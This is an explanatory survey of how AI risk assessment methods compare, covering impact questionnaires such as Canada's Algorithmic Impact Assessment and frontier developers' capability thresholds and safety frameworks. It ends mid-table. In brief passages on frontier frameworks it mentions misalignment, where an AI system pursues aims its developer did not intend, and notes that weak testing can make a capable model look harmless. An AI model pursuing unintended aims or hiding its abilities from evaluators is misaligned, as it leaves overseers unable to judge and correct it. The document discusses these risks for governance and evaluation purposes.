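# How AI risk assessment methods compare: what surveys of them have found

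## What an AI risk assessment is and who has compared the methods

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. It is one part of risk management, which also includes measures to reduce and monitor risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists AI developers, organisations that use AI systems, outside evaluators and regulators among those who can do this work. Their methods vary widely. The term "risk assessment" can refer to a government department's questionnaire about software it plans to use, or to an AI company's tests of whether its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon.

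Since 2022, several researchers and consultancies have surveyed and compared these methods. Their comparisons depend on a few terms that predate the AI models people now apply them to.

### The basic terms

Most of the terms come from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, contains the standard definitions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, wrote it for people who draft safety standards.

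A hazard is a potential source of harm. For an AI model, it might be the ability to write convincing fraudulent messages, or a tendency to misread dates on scanned forms. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The same hazard can pose different risks in different settings. For example, a model that misreads dates poses hardly any risk in an office where nobody relies on the dates. Under Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage.

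A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Risk tolerance is the greatest risk that an organisation or a regulator will accept, though standard definitions differ slightly. ISO and the IEC base the tolerable level on "the current values of society". *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST, which is now revising the framework, does not prescribe a level. The difference matters because the harm often falls on someone other than the organisation that accepts the risk.

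In this vocabulary, a product is safe if its remaining risk is tolerable, and some risk always remains. Guide 51 recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because readers can easily mistake the word "safe" for a guarantee.

### A benefits agency buys a model

In an invented example, a public agency that pays out benefits buys access to a general-purpose AI model, one that can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. The agency uses the model to sort incoming claims into those to pay, those to refuse and those a caseworker should read, and to answer claimants' questions online. The company that built the model is the developer. The agency is the deployer because it puts the model to a particular use.

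The system may refuse people who are entitled to money, and some of them will miss their rent. The developer also sells the same model to many other customers, some of whom may use it to write fraudulent messages or attack computer networks. The agency is well placed to study wrongful refusals because it holds the claims and deals with the claimants, but it knows nothing about the other customers. The developer is better placed to study misuse by those customers but knows nothing about the claimants. NIST points out that this is a general difficulty with AI, since developers often have no information about how an organisation will use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not consider.

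### The five steps

Most methods follow, more or less closely, the process in ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a short standard that any organisation can use for any type of risk. ISO says nobody can be certified against it. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023 and has since listed it for revision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adapts the process to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

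In planning, an organisation settles what it is assessing, in what setting, and by what criteria it will judge the results. The agency has to decide, for instance, whether the online assistant belongs in the same assessment as the sorting of claims. It also has to consider what Guide 51 calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning any unintended use that follows from predictable human behaviour, such as a caseworker approving every refusal unread because the queue is long. Finally, it has to decide how much error it will tolerate. If it receives 40,000 valid claims a year, it might accept at most 100 wrongful refusals among them. It is better to set that limit before testing, because an agency that waits for the results will be tempted to choose whatever error rate the system already has.

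Identification is the search for risk sources, the events that could follow from them, the controls already in place and the consequences. The agency's list might include payslips that the model cannot read, claimants who write poorly in the official language, a change in the benefit rules that the model does not reflect, and an online assistant that gives out the wrong deadline. A risk left off the list usually goes unanalysed.

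Analysis means estimating likelihood and consequences. ISO chose the word "likelihood" over "probability" so that it would cover a verbal judgement such as "rare" as well as a measured frequency. The agency can measure likelihood by running the model on old claims for which it knows the right answer. It finds that the model refuses 2 in every 100 valid claims, which would come to 800 people a year. Severity is harder to estimate, because some of the 800 will wait two weeks for a correction and others will lose their homes.

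Evaluation compares the estimate with the criteria from the planning step. Eight hundred is more than 100, so the agency cannot accept the risk as it stands.

Mitigation reduces the risk until it is acceptable. Under Guide 51, designers should change the design first, add guards where they can't, and rely on instructions to users only after that, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. Suppose the agency starts with a guard by having a caseworker read every refusal before it goes out, and the caseworker catches three in four of the wrong ones. The residual risk is then 200 wrongful refusals a year, still double the tolerance. If the agency instead changes the design so that the model can only approve a claim or pass it to a caseworker, the model can no longer refuse anybody. But the caseworkers then have a longer queue, and people with valid claims wait longer for their money.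 Guide 51 warns drafters that a measure against one risk can produce another that is also intolerable, so the agency has to assess the risks again.

Strictly speaking, only the three middle steps (identification, analysis and evaluation) make up the assessment. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) follows ISO 31000 in defining it this way. The three steps inform a decision about what to do, and acting on that decision comes afterwards. Other documents divide the process differently. Guide 51 treats identification as part of analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines analysis and evaluation into a single category and adds another for governance, which concerns who makes the decisions and who checks them. These differences are mostly in how the steps are grouped, but they mean that two documents with "risk assessment" in the title may cover different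 steps.

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 differ more fundamentally in how they define risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be good or bad. Under that definition, the agency could count a missed processing target as a risk, and it could "treat" the risk of lawsuits by buying insurance, which would not help the claimants. Ziosi and colleagues therefore take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but their idea of risk from Guide 51, where risk means harm to people, property or the environment. They also write "mitigation" where ISO 31000 has "treatment", to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which don't reduce harm.

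### Four approaches

The five steps do not specify how to carry them out, and four approaches to doing so have developed. An organisation can answer a structured set of questions about one use of AI, such as who depends on the benefit payments and how a claimant can appeal. A developer can test its model's abilities and commit to act once the model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. An assessor can borrow techniques from hazardous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for example diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. Specialists can build a numerical risk model, which divides the path from hazard to harm into steps and gives each a probability.

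The approaches often address different harms, so they don't always compete. A threshold for a model's skill in cyberattacks concerns what the developer's other customers might do with it, but doesn't help a claimant who has missed the rent.

### Why the surveys multiplied

Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments while leaving the method mostly undefined, which has created much of the demand for surveys of methods. An early survey, Ernst & Young and Trilateral Research's *A survey of artificial intelligence risk assessment methodologies* (2022), was expressly meant to inform policymakers and the writing of rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research body, reviewed assessment methods alongside draft regulations that would require organisations to anticipate risk, and asked whether developers, buyers or regulators should use the methods.

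Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires that the residual risk of an AI system the Act classes as high-risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article gives no figure for acceptable risk and no procedure for arriving at one. European standards bodies are still writing the standards meant to turn such duties into working routines. The EU has delayed the duties through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to let companies have the standards and guidelines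 before the requirements apply.

Developers of the largest models face a similar problem under different rules. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave most of the details open. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, for instance, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and there is no consensus on which methods qualify.

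Lawmakers have partly solved the problem by relying on the companies' own documents. After the Seoul summit, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what would count as a violation remains unclear. The wording of these frameworks matters more if they are going to serve as legal standards, which is why Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out to establish what they commit each company to do.

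Law is only part of the explanation, because there were also many methods to choose from. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, searched in November 2022 for assessment frameworks in practical use and selected 16, ten of which had been released or last updated that year. They worried that people choosing a framework could not get a clear view of what was available. Koessler and Schuett argued that companies aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, needed to look at what risk managers in older industries already did. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing standards for AI risk management deal mainly with narrow systems, those with one job, and were largely drafted before general-purpose models arrived.

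The main surveys, in order of publication, are these:

| Survey | Date | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young and Trilateral Research | January 2022 | Approaches in law, international bodies, standards organisations, industry, civil society and academic work |
| Xia and colleagues | 2023 | 16 assessment frameworks from governments, non-governmental organisations and industry |
| Koessler and Schuett | July 2023 | Ten risk assessment techniques from other industries |
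| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | The frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies, against 65 criteria |
| Ziosi and colleagues | April 2026 | Literature on each of the five steps, searched for unsolved problems |
| Jackson and colleagues | September 2026 | Two proposals for numerical risk models, with open questions from a workshop of 22 experts |

This list isn't exhaustive. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the research organisation METR, among others, have also reviewed company frameworks. Nearly all of these surveys compare written material, such as questionnaires, company policies, descriptions of techniques and published proposals. That is a sensible place to begin, and it is often all that outsiders can see, but a thorough document doesn't guarantee a thorough assessment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores have this limitation, since a company's written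 commitments may not reflect what it does.

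## Approach one: question the use of the system

An impact assessment is a structured set of questions about how a particular use of AI may affect people. The organisation planning to use the system normally answers them itself, in writing, before the system goes live. Governments adopted the method early. Of the 16 assessment frameworks that Xia and colleagues collected, nine came wholly or partly from governments, and 13 used a questionnaire or checklist.

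### The case for asking about the use

If a furniture retailer used the same model as the benefits agency, errors in 2 of every 100 documents would send some customers the wrong catalogue, whereas at the agency they stop people's rent money. Testing the model would not reveal this difference in harm, because it depends on the claimants' savings, how long a correction takes and whether anyone reads appeals. The agency has to ask about these things because it is able to find them out.

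Accuracy tests miss some harms. A model can sort every claim correctly while claimants don't know that software is involved or can't challenge the result. A 2% error rate also doesn't show whose claims were sorted wrongly. If most of them came from people who write poorly in the official language, the agency has a discrimination problem, but it will measure that problem only if someone thinks to ask about it.

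Asking early also leaves open the option of not using AI. Canadian officials must state whether they considered a process without automation, and the Dutch assessment leads to a decision on whether to deploy the algorithm.

The EU has put this reasoning into law. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains that Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and private operators of public services to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it. If they find harmful effects, they must plan measures against them or promptly inform the provider and the national authorities. The Act treats systems that judge eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so a European version of the agency would have to make this assessment.

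### How the main tools work

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known tool and the least prescriptive. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For the agency, mapping would mean working out who depends on the payments and how the system could fail them. Measuring would mean, for example, comparing the refusal rate of people who write poorly in the official language with everyone else's. Managing would mean deciding which problems to fix first and fixing them. Governing would mean deciding which official has the authority to stop the system. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the organisation, with suggestions in a companion playbook. Xia and colleagues therefore class it as "descriptive", in contrast to "procedural" tools with set steps. They worked from the August 2022 draft, which version 1.0 replaced in January 2023.

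The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a questionnaire. An expert group appointed by the European Commission arranged the questions by ethical principle, such as fairness or transparency. The list is available as an interactive online tool in which later questions can depend on earlier answers. At the end, the team sees a chart of its risk level under each principle. ALTAI dates from July 2020, before today's general-purpose models existed.

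The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) is closer to a guide for a meeting. Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. People with legal, ethical and technical expertise meet to discuss the algorithm's data, then its workings, then the use of its output. They weigh the expected benefits against the damage to fundamental rights, then decide whether to go ahead, make changes or stop. Xia and colleagues found that FRAIA was the only one of the 16 frameworks they reviewed to specify who should answer the questions at each stage.

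The original IAMA ran to 95 pages, about three quarters of them explanation, according to an interview that the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published. The current version dates from February 2026. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) reports that Utrecht simplified the tool, moved guidance into a separate document and marked the questions that relate to Article 27.

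Companies have impact assessments too, but publish few of them. The only one in Xia and colleagues' sample is Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, from June 2022. A product team describes its system, the intended uses, the people with a stake in it and the likely benefits and harms, then assesses the system against set requirements. This makes the team think about users before launch, but a team building a product for thousands of customers has to guess at the settings where it will be used, which the benefits agency would know first-hand.

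### Canada's tool, applied to the benefits agency

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment goes further than these because it scores the answers and uses the score to determine a department's duties. Federal departments must complete and publish the assessment before they put an automated decision system into service. The rule also covers software that only assists an official, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department could not avoid it by having a caseworker make the final decision.

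The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, gives the current scoring rules. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the "raw impact score". Questions about data account for 55 of them, and questions about the system's impact on people account for 52.

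If the agency were a Canadian department, its staff would complete much of the form by ticking boxes. Going by the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), they would record that the decisions concern social assistance, that a private company built the model and that its workings are hard to explain. They would rate, on four-step scales, the effect on claimants' rights, health and economic interests, and the harm to anyone the system wrongly overlooks. They would also answer a question on whether performance differs between groups of clients. The form covers severity thoroughly but barely covers likelihood, and it has no question on how many valid claims the model refuses, the figure that decided the agency's own assessment.

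The system falls into one of four levels, depending on its raw score as a share of the maximum. The duties in this table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Secretariat has since amended.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system alone | Nobody |
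| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | Nobody |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

If the agency's answers add up to 95 points, it has scored 56% of the maximum of 169. That puts the system at Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each claim. The staff then answer the mitigation questions. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw score, so the agency needs 62 points. If it gets them, its score falls to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points or fewer, the system stays at Level III.

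A single mitigation point can therefore decide whether the department has to keep a person in the process. If the agency treated its Level II rating as permission to stop having caseworkers read every refusal, wrongful refusals would rise from 200 a year back to 800. The 62 points may also have little to do with refusals, because departments earn points for audit trails, privacy safeguards and consultations too.

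The deduction still has some merit, because it gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early and changes the level only for systems not far above a boundary. A system falls from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between 51% and about 59% of the maximum, and from Level IV to Level III only between 76% and about 88%. The 80% threshold is harder to defend, because a department with 62 points gets the same deduction as one with 77, while a department with 61 gets nothing.

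The Secretariat instructs staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. It is not cautious for risk questions, because a department that knows little about the model it has bought can get a lower impact score than one that investigated and found problems. In the 2025 wording, staff can answer "unsure" to a few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases, but must explain why.

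Public Services and Procurement Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers a prototype AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay cases. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, with maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier tool page. The assistant had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37, the lowest whole number that qualifies for the deduction. The deduction reduced the score from 54 to 46 but did not change the assistant's level, because both scores fall within Level II.

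Revisions to the questionnaire can matter more. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a raw score of 27 and Level II for a system that helps recalculate employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level, Level I, for a second system that does the same kind of work. The two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire, which probably explains the reversal. Comparing levels from different years therefore requires knowing which version each assessment used.

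### What Xia and colleagues found

Xia and colleagues searched academic databases and Google for frameworks, then excluded the academic papers. They wanted tools that organisations were using, and found that the papers either discussed those same tools or lacked detail on how to carry out an assessment. The survey therefore stays close to practice but omits techniques that researchers had developed and nobody had yet adopted. It also omits companies' internal frameworks, because it could cover only public ones. To select the frameworks, one researcher rated how concrete each candidate was, and two others reviewed the ratings.

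They then checked which of four "risk factors" each framework covered. In the agency's case, a hazard might be a large number of badly scanned payslips. Exposure is the people the hazard could affect, here the claimants who rely on the money. A vulnerability is a weakness inside the system, such as the model's inability to read those scans. "Mitigation risk" includes residual risk and any new risk that a safeguard creates, such as the agency's longer queue.

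All 16 frameworks consider vulnerability, and 15 consider hazard and exposure. Only two mention mitigation risk, both briefly. The assurance framework of New South Wales, Australia, includes the question "Are there any residual risks?", and the framework from ECP, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, includes one on whether serious harm is still possible after the planned mitigations. This gap is the survey's most serious finding, because assessors cannot judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable without estimating it.

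The frameworks also give little detail on remedies. Five specify mitigations, including ALTAI and the Canadian tool. Seven mention mitigation without specifying any, including NIST's framework and the Dutch assessment, and four leave it out, including Microsoft's template. Only five name contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge a decision, which would matter greatly to a claimant who has lost a payment. Only three consider the people who buy AI systems, although many public bodies buy theirs.

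Their main criticism is that nearly all the frameworks depend on assessors' answers, which reflect their own biases, beliefs and experience. For example, the department's staff rated the Canadian pay assistant's effect on people's health and well-being as moderate, explaining that it would spare employees repetitive work, which benefits staff and poses no risk to anyone waiting for pay. They rated its effect on people's economic interests as little or none, although the system is meant to help settle pay problems. The prototype was running on synthetic data, which may explain the low rating, but another team could reasonably have answered both questions differently.

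Xia and colleagues want objective tools and techniques to support the answers, and they call for frameworks that are "concrete and connected". A framework that lists sources of AI bias but offers no way of dealing with them, for example, is not concrete. A framework is connected if each high-level question is supported by a lower-level technique and the order of the questions reflects how they depend on each other. For the agency, a question about fairness would have to lead to a comparison of refusal rates between groups, a named person to run it, a limit on the acceptable gap and a list of remedies with their drawbacks. Only ALTAI came close to being connected, because of its branching questions. Half the frameworks set out the steps of the assessment to some extent, but none detailed the staff time, data or money needed for each step.

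This is a sensible specification, but Xia and colleagues did not build a framework to test it, and they say it is unclear how well the existing ones work. Their survey also describes the frameworks as they stood in 2022. Since then NIST has finished the first version of its framework, the Dutch have rewritten theirs, and the Canadian questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions to 65.

Canada has partly addressed the criticism that these assessments are subjective. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), outside experts first check a department's answers against the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The check applies only from Level II upwards, so it misses the most serious errors,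 in which a department underrates its system so badly that it lands in Level I.

### The defence, and the experience so far

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that most public bodies would otherwise do no assessment. An older version of the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, has about 80 questions and takes at least 35 minutes. Its users do not need to write code or have access to the inside of the model, which the benefits agency would not get anyway. Lawyers, claimants' representatives and officials who know the claimants can all take part.

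Some harms are also hard to measure. A test can establish how often the model refuses valid claims, but not how degrading it is to lose a payment because of software and have nobody to complain to. A rating of "high impact" on dignity is a matter of judgement, and more testing would not change that. The form can put the judgement and the reasons for it on record, where outsiders can dispute them, as anyone can with the pay assistant's ratings. Some people do use these records. The World Privacy Forum, in an article that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also published, interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's systems affect his clients.

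The best-documented trial of a thoughtful assessment, as opposed to a cursory one, took place in the Netherlands in 2023. Utrecht University and a government IT team guided fifteen organisations, including municipalities, the tax administration and the education inspectorate, through the original Dutch assessment. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who had doubted its usefulness were always pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing from colleagues in other roles and said they better understood why fundamental rights were worth discussing.

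The participants also found the process slow at times and some of the questions irrelevant. They did not always know when an answer was good enough, and there was concern that organisations would treat the assessment as a formality. The organisers first invited only municipalities but got too few applications. They then opened the trial to other public bodies and still struggled to fill it. Some organisations could not tell whether their software counted as an algorithm or affected fundamental rights, and others lacked the staff. Straatman and colleagues recommended a short preliminary scan to decide which systems need the full process, and an independent moderator to lead the discussion.

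These results probably make the tool look better than it is. The organisations had volunteered, and the people who guided the sessions also collected the feedback. In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, a journal article on the same fifteen cases, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025) disclose that the interior ministry commissioned their own university unit to run them. The complaints are more informative than the praise because the organisers had little to gain by reporting them.

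There is far more research on companies, but most of it relies on industry practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025, and it defines empirical work as research that involves practitioners through interviews, surveys, workshops and similar methods. Such studies can show how staff experience an assessment, but they are poor evidence of whether it benefited the people affected by the system.

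*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), which draws on interviews with 26 privacy professionals, including lawyers, consultants and engineers, describes a problem that better questions would not solve. Deployers have to assess a system's effects on people's rights, but they may be unable to fix the system if it belongs to a powerful provider. Suppose the benefits agency assesses its model well and finds that it refuses people who write poorly in the official language three times as often as everyone else. The agency can send those claims to caseworkers or stop using the model. It cannot retrain the model, and a developer with thousands of larger customers may not hurry to do so for the agency.

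## Approach two: test the model and act when it crosses a threshold

The company that sold the benefits agency its model can retrain the model but can't study everything its customers do with it. Developers of frontier models therefore tend to assess the model itself. They test whether it can do certain dangerous things, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Each developer announces in advance, in its frontier safety framework, what it will do if the model can.

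### The developers' case

Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use. That suits the agency, which can describe its use in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Ziosi and colleagues explain that what such a model can do varies with the instructions people give it, the tools they connect to it and the systems they build around it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer that tried to complete Canada's questionnaire would need a separate form for every customer, and some customers would lie about their use.

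A test of what the model can do covers all customers at once. If nobody can get the model to help with a biological weapon, the developer doesn't need to know which customers would have asked. The developer can also run the test before release, when it can still withhold the model.

Timing matters more for frontier AI than for older industries. Airlines became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow such learning, because some harms could be global or irreversible and because models' abilities may improve before anyone has built adequate safeguards. A company that publishes its response in advance will also find it harder to talk itself out of acting once it has a finished product and a launch date.

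Capability tests measure a hazard, the model's dangerous abilities, but not how many people would try to exploit those abilities or how far they would get. A capability threshold is therefore a substitute for an estimate of risk, and researchers dispute how well such tests predict harm.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed this approach in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted the first policy based on it that September. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish such a policy, and four more have since joined them. Six of the companies that promised, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

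### From a list of dangers to a decision

A developer first chooses which dangers to test for. METR found that the most common choices were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated AI research is included because a model that speeds up AI development could bring on the other dangers sooner. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's framework covered five areas, including manipulation of the public and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research into their likelihood too immature.

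Few companies explain such omissions, though OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a danger, including that it be plausible, measurable, severe and new. OpenAI's severity criterion alone would exclude wrongful refusals of benefits, because it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The developer then sets thresholds by working backwards from a catastrophe to the abilities a model would need to help cause it, and describing those abilities in words. Many thresholds concern uplift, meaning what the model adds to what a person could do without it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

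Whether a model crosses a threshold depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is fixed at 2021, everything AI has added since then counts. If a developer compares its model with whatever is on the market today, a model that matches a dangerous rival adds nothing and so doesn't cross the threshold. Meta's framework, in the version METR quoted, leaned towards comparison with the current market, because a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios.

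A developer might then compare the model's answers to biology questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help. Anthropic did both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and also tested how well it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen. Testers have to work hard to bring out a model's full abilities, a process known as elicitation, because a weak test can make a capable model look harmless. They also have to repeat the tests, since users keep finding better tools and techniques after release. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver committed to doing so every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

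If the model crosses a threshold, the developer applies two main types of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Deployment safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users and limits on who gets access. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer holds the model back.

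### Stopping a release or tightening the safeguards

Companies attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. Some thresholds stop a release or end a training run. Others let the company continue but require stricter safeguards at each higher level of ability. Microsoft's framework has four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI's has two main ones. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

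A series of thresholds can include a stopping rule in case the safeguards for the next one are not ready in time. Anthropic's original policy was the best-known example. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the company grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model past a threshold only after introducing the ASL-3 safeguards and confirming with a further test that the model did not need stronger ones.

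Anthropic dropped the pause in February 2026. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists two sets of measures for each threshold. The first is what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

Anthropic's own plans can be much less demanding than what it recommends for the industry. One threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to design new biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry have safeguards that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to bypass reliably, and probably security strong enough to resist some of the most capable thieves.

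Anthropic justified the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, which it aims to have outside experts review.

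The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

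Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would give the lead to less careful companies. But Anthropic would decide whether that is true, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. If every developer reasons this way, no threshold will stop any of them. The old rule also gave outsiders a simple way to tell when the company had broken its word, and it is harder to hold a company to a report that explains why the risk is acceptable.

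### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is one of the few that include a number, but it was still hard to apply. Under the policy, Anthropic has met the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling.

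Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as the industry would normally make in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.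 Its documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both this and the 10 November announcement can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

The evidence about earlier models was also close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unpublished version of that report, calculated that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most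 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. It seems unlikely that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A Canadian department with 61 mitigation points instead of 62 also falls just short of a cutoff, but its points can be counted.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. If the company waits for those results, it will introduce its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

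The policy does not require Anthropic to stop work at this point, so for now the company decides how to respond. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, carry out ambitious security research, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings, subject to outside review. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

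### What the frameworks have in common

Three organisations have described the frameworks without grading them: METR, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by several large developers. Stelling and colleagues, citing the Forum's 2024 comparison, say the frameworks typically contain a process for finding and assessing risks, thresholds, mitigations, commitments to pause and governance arrangements. In December 2025, METR counted how many of the 12 published frameworks contain each of nine elements.

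| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
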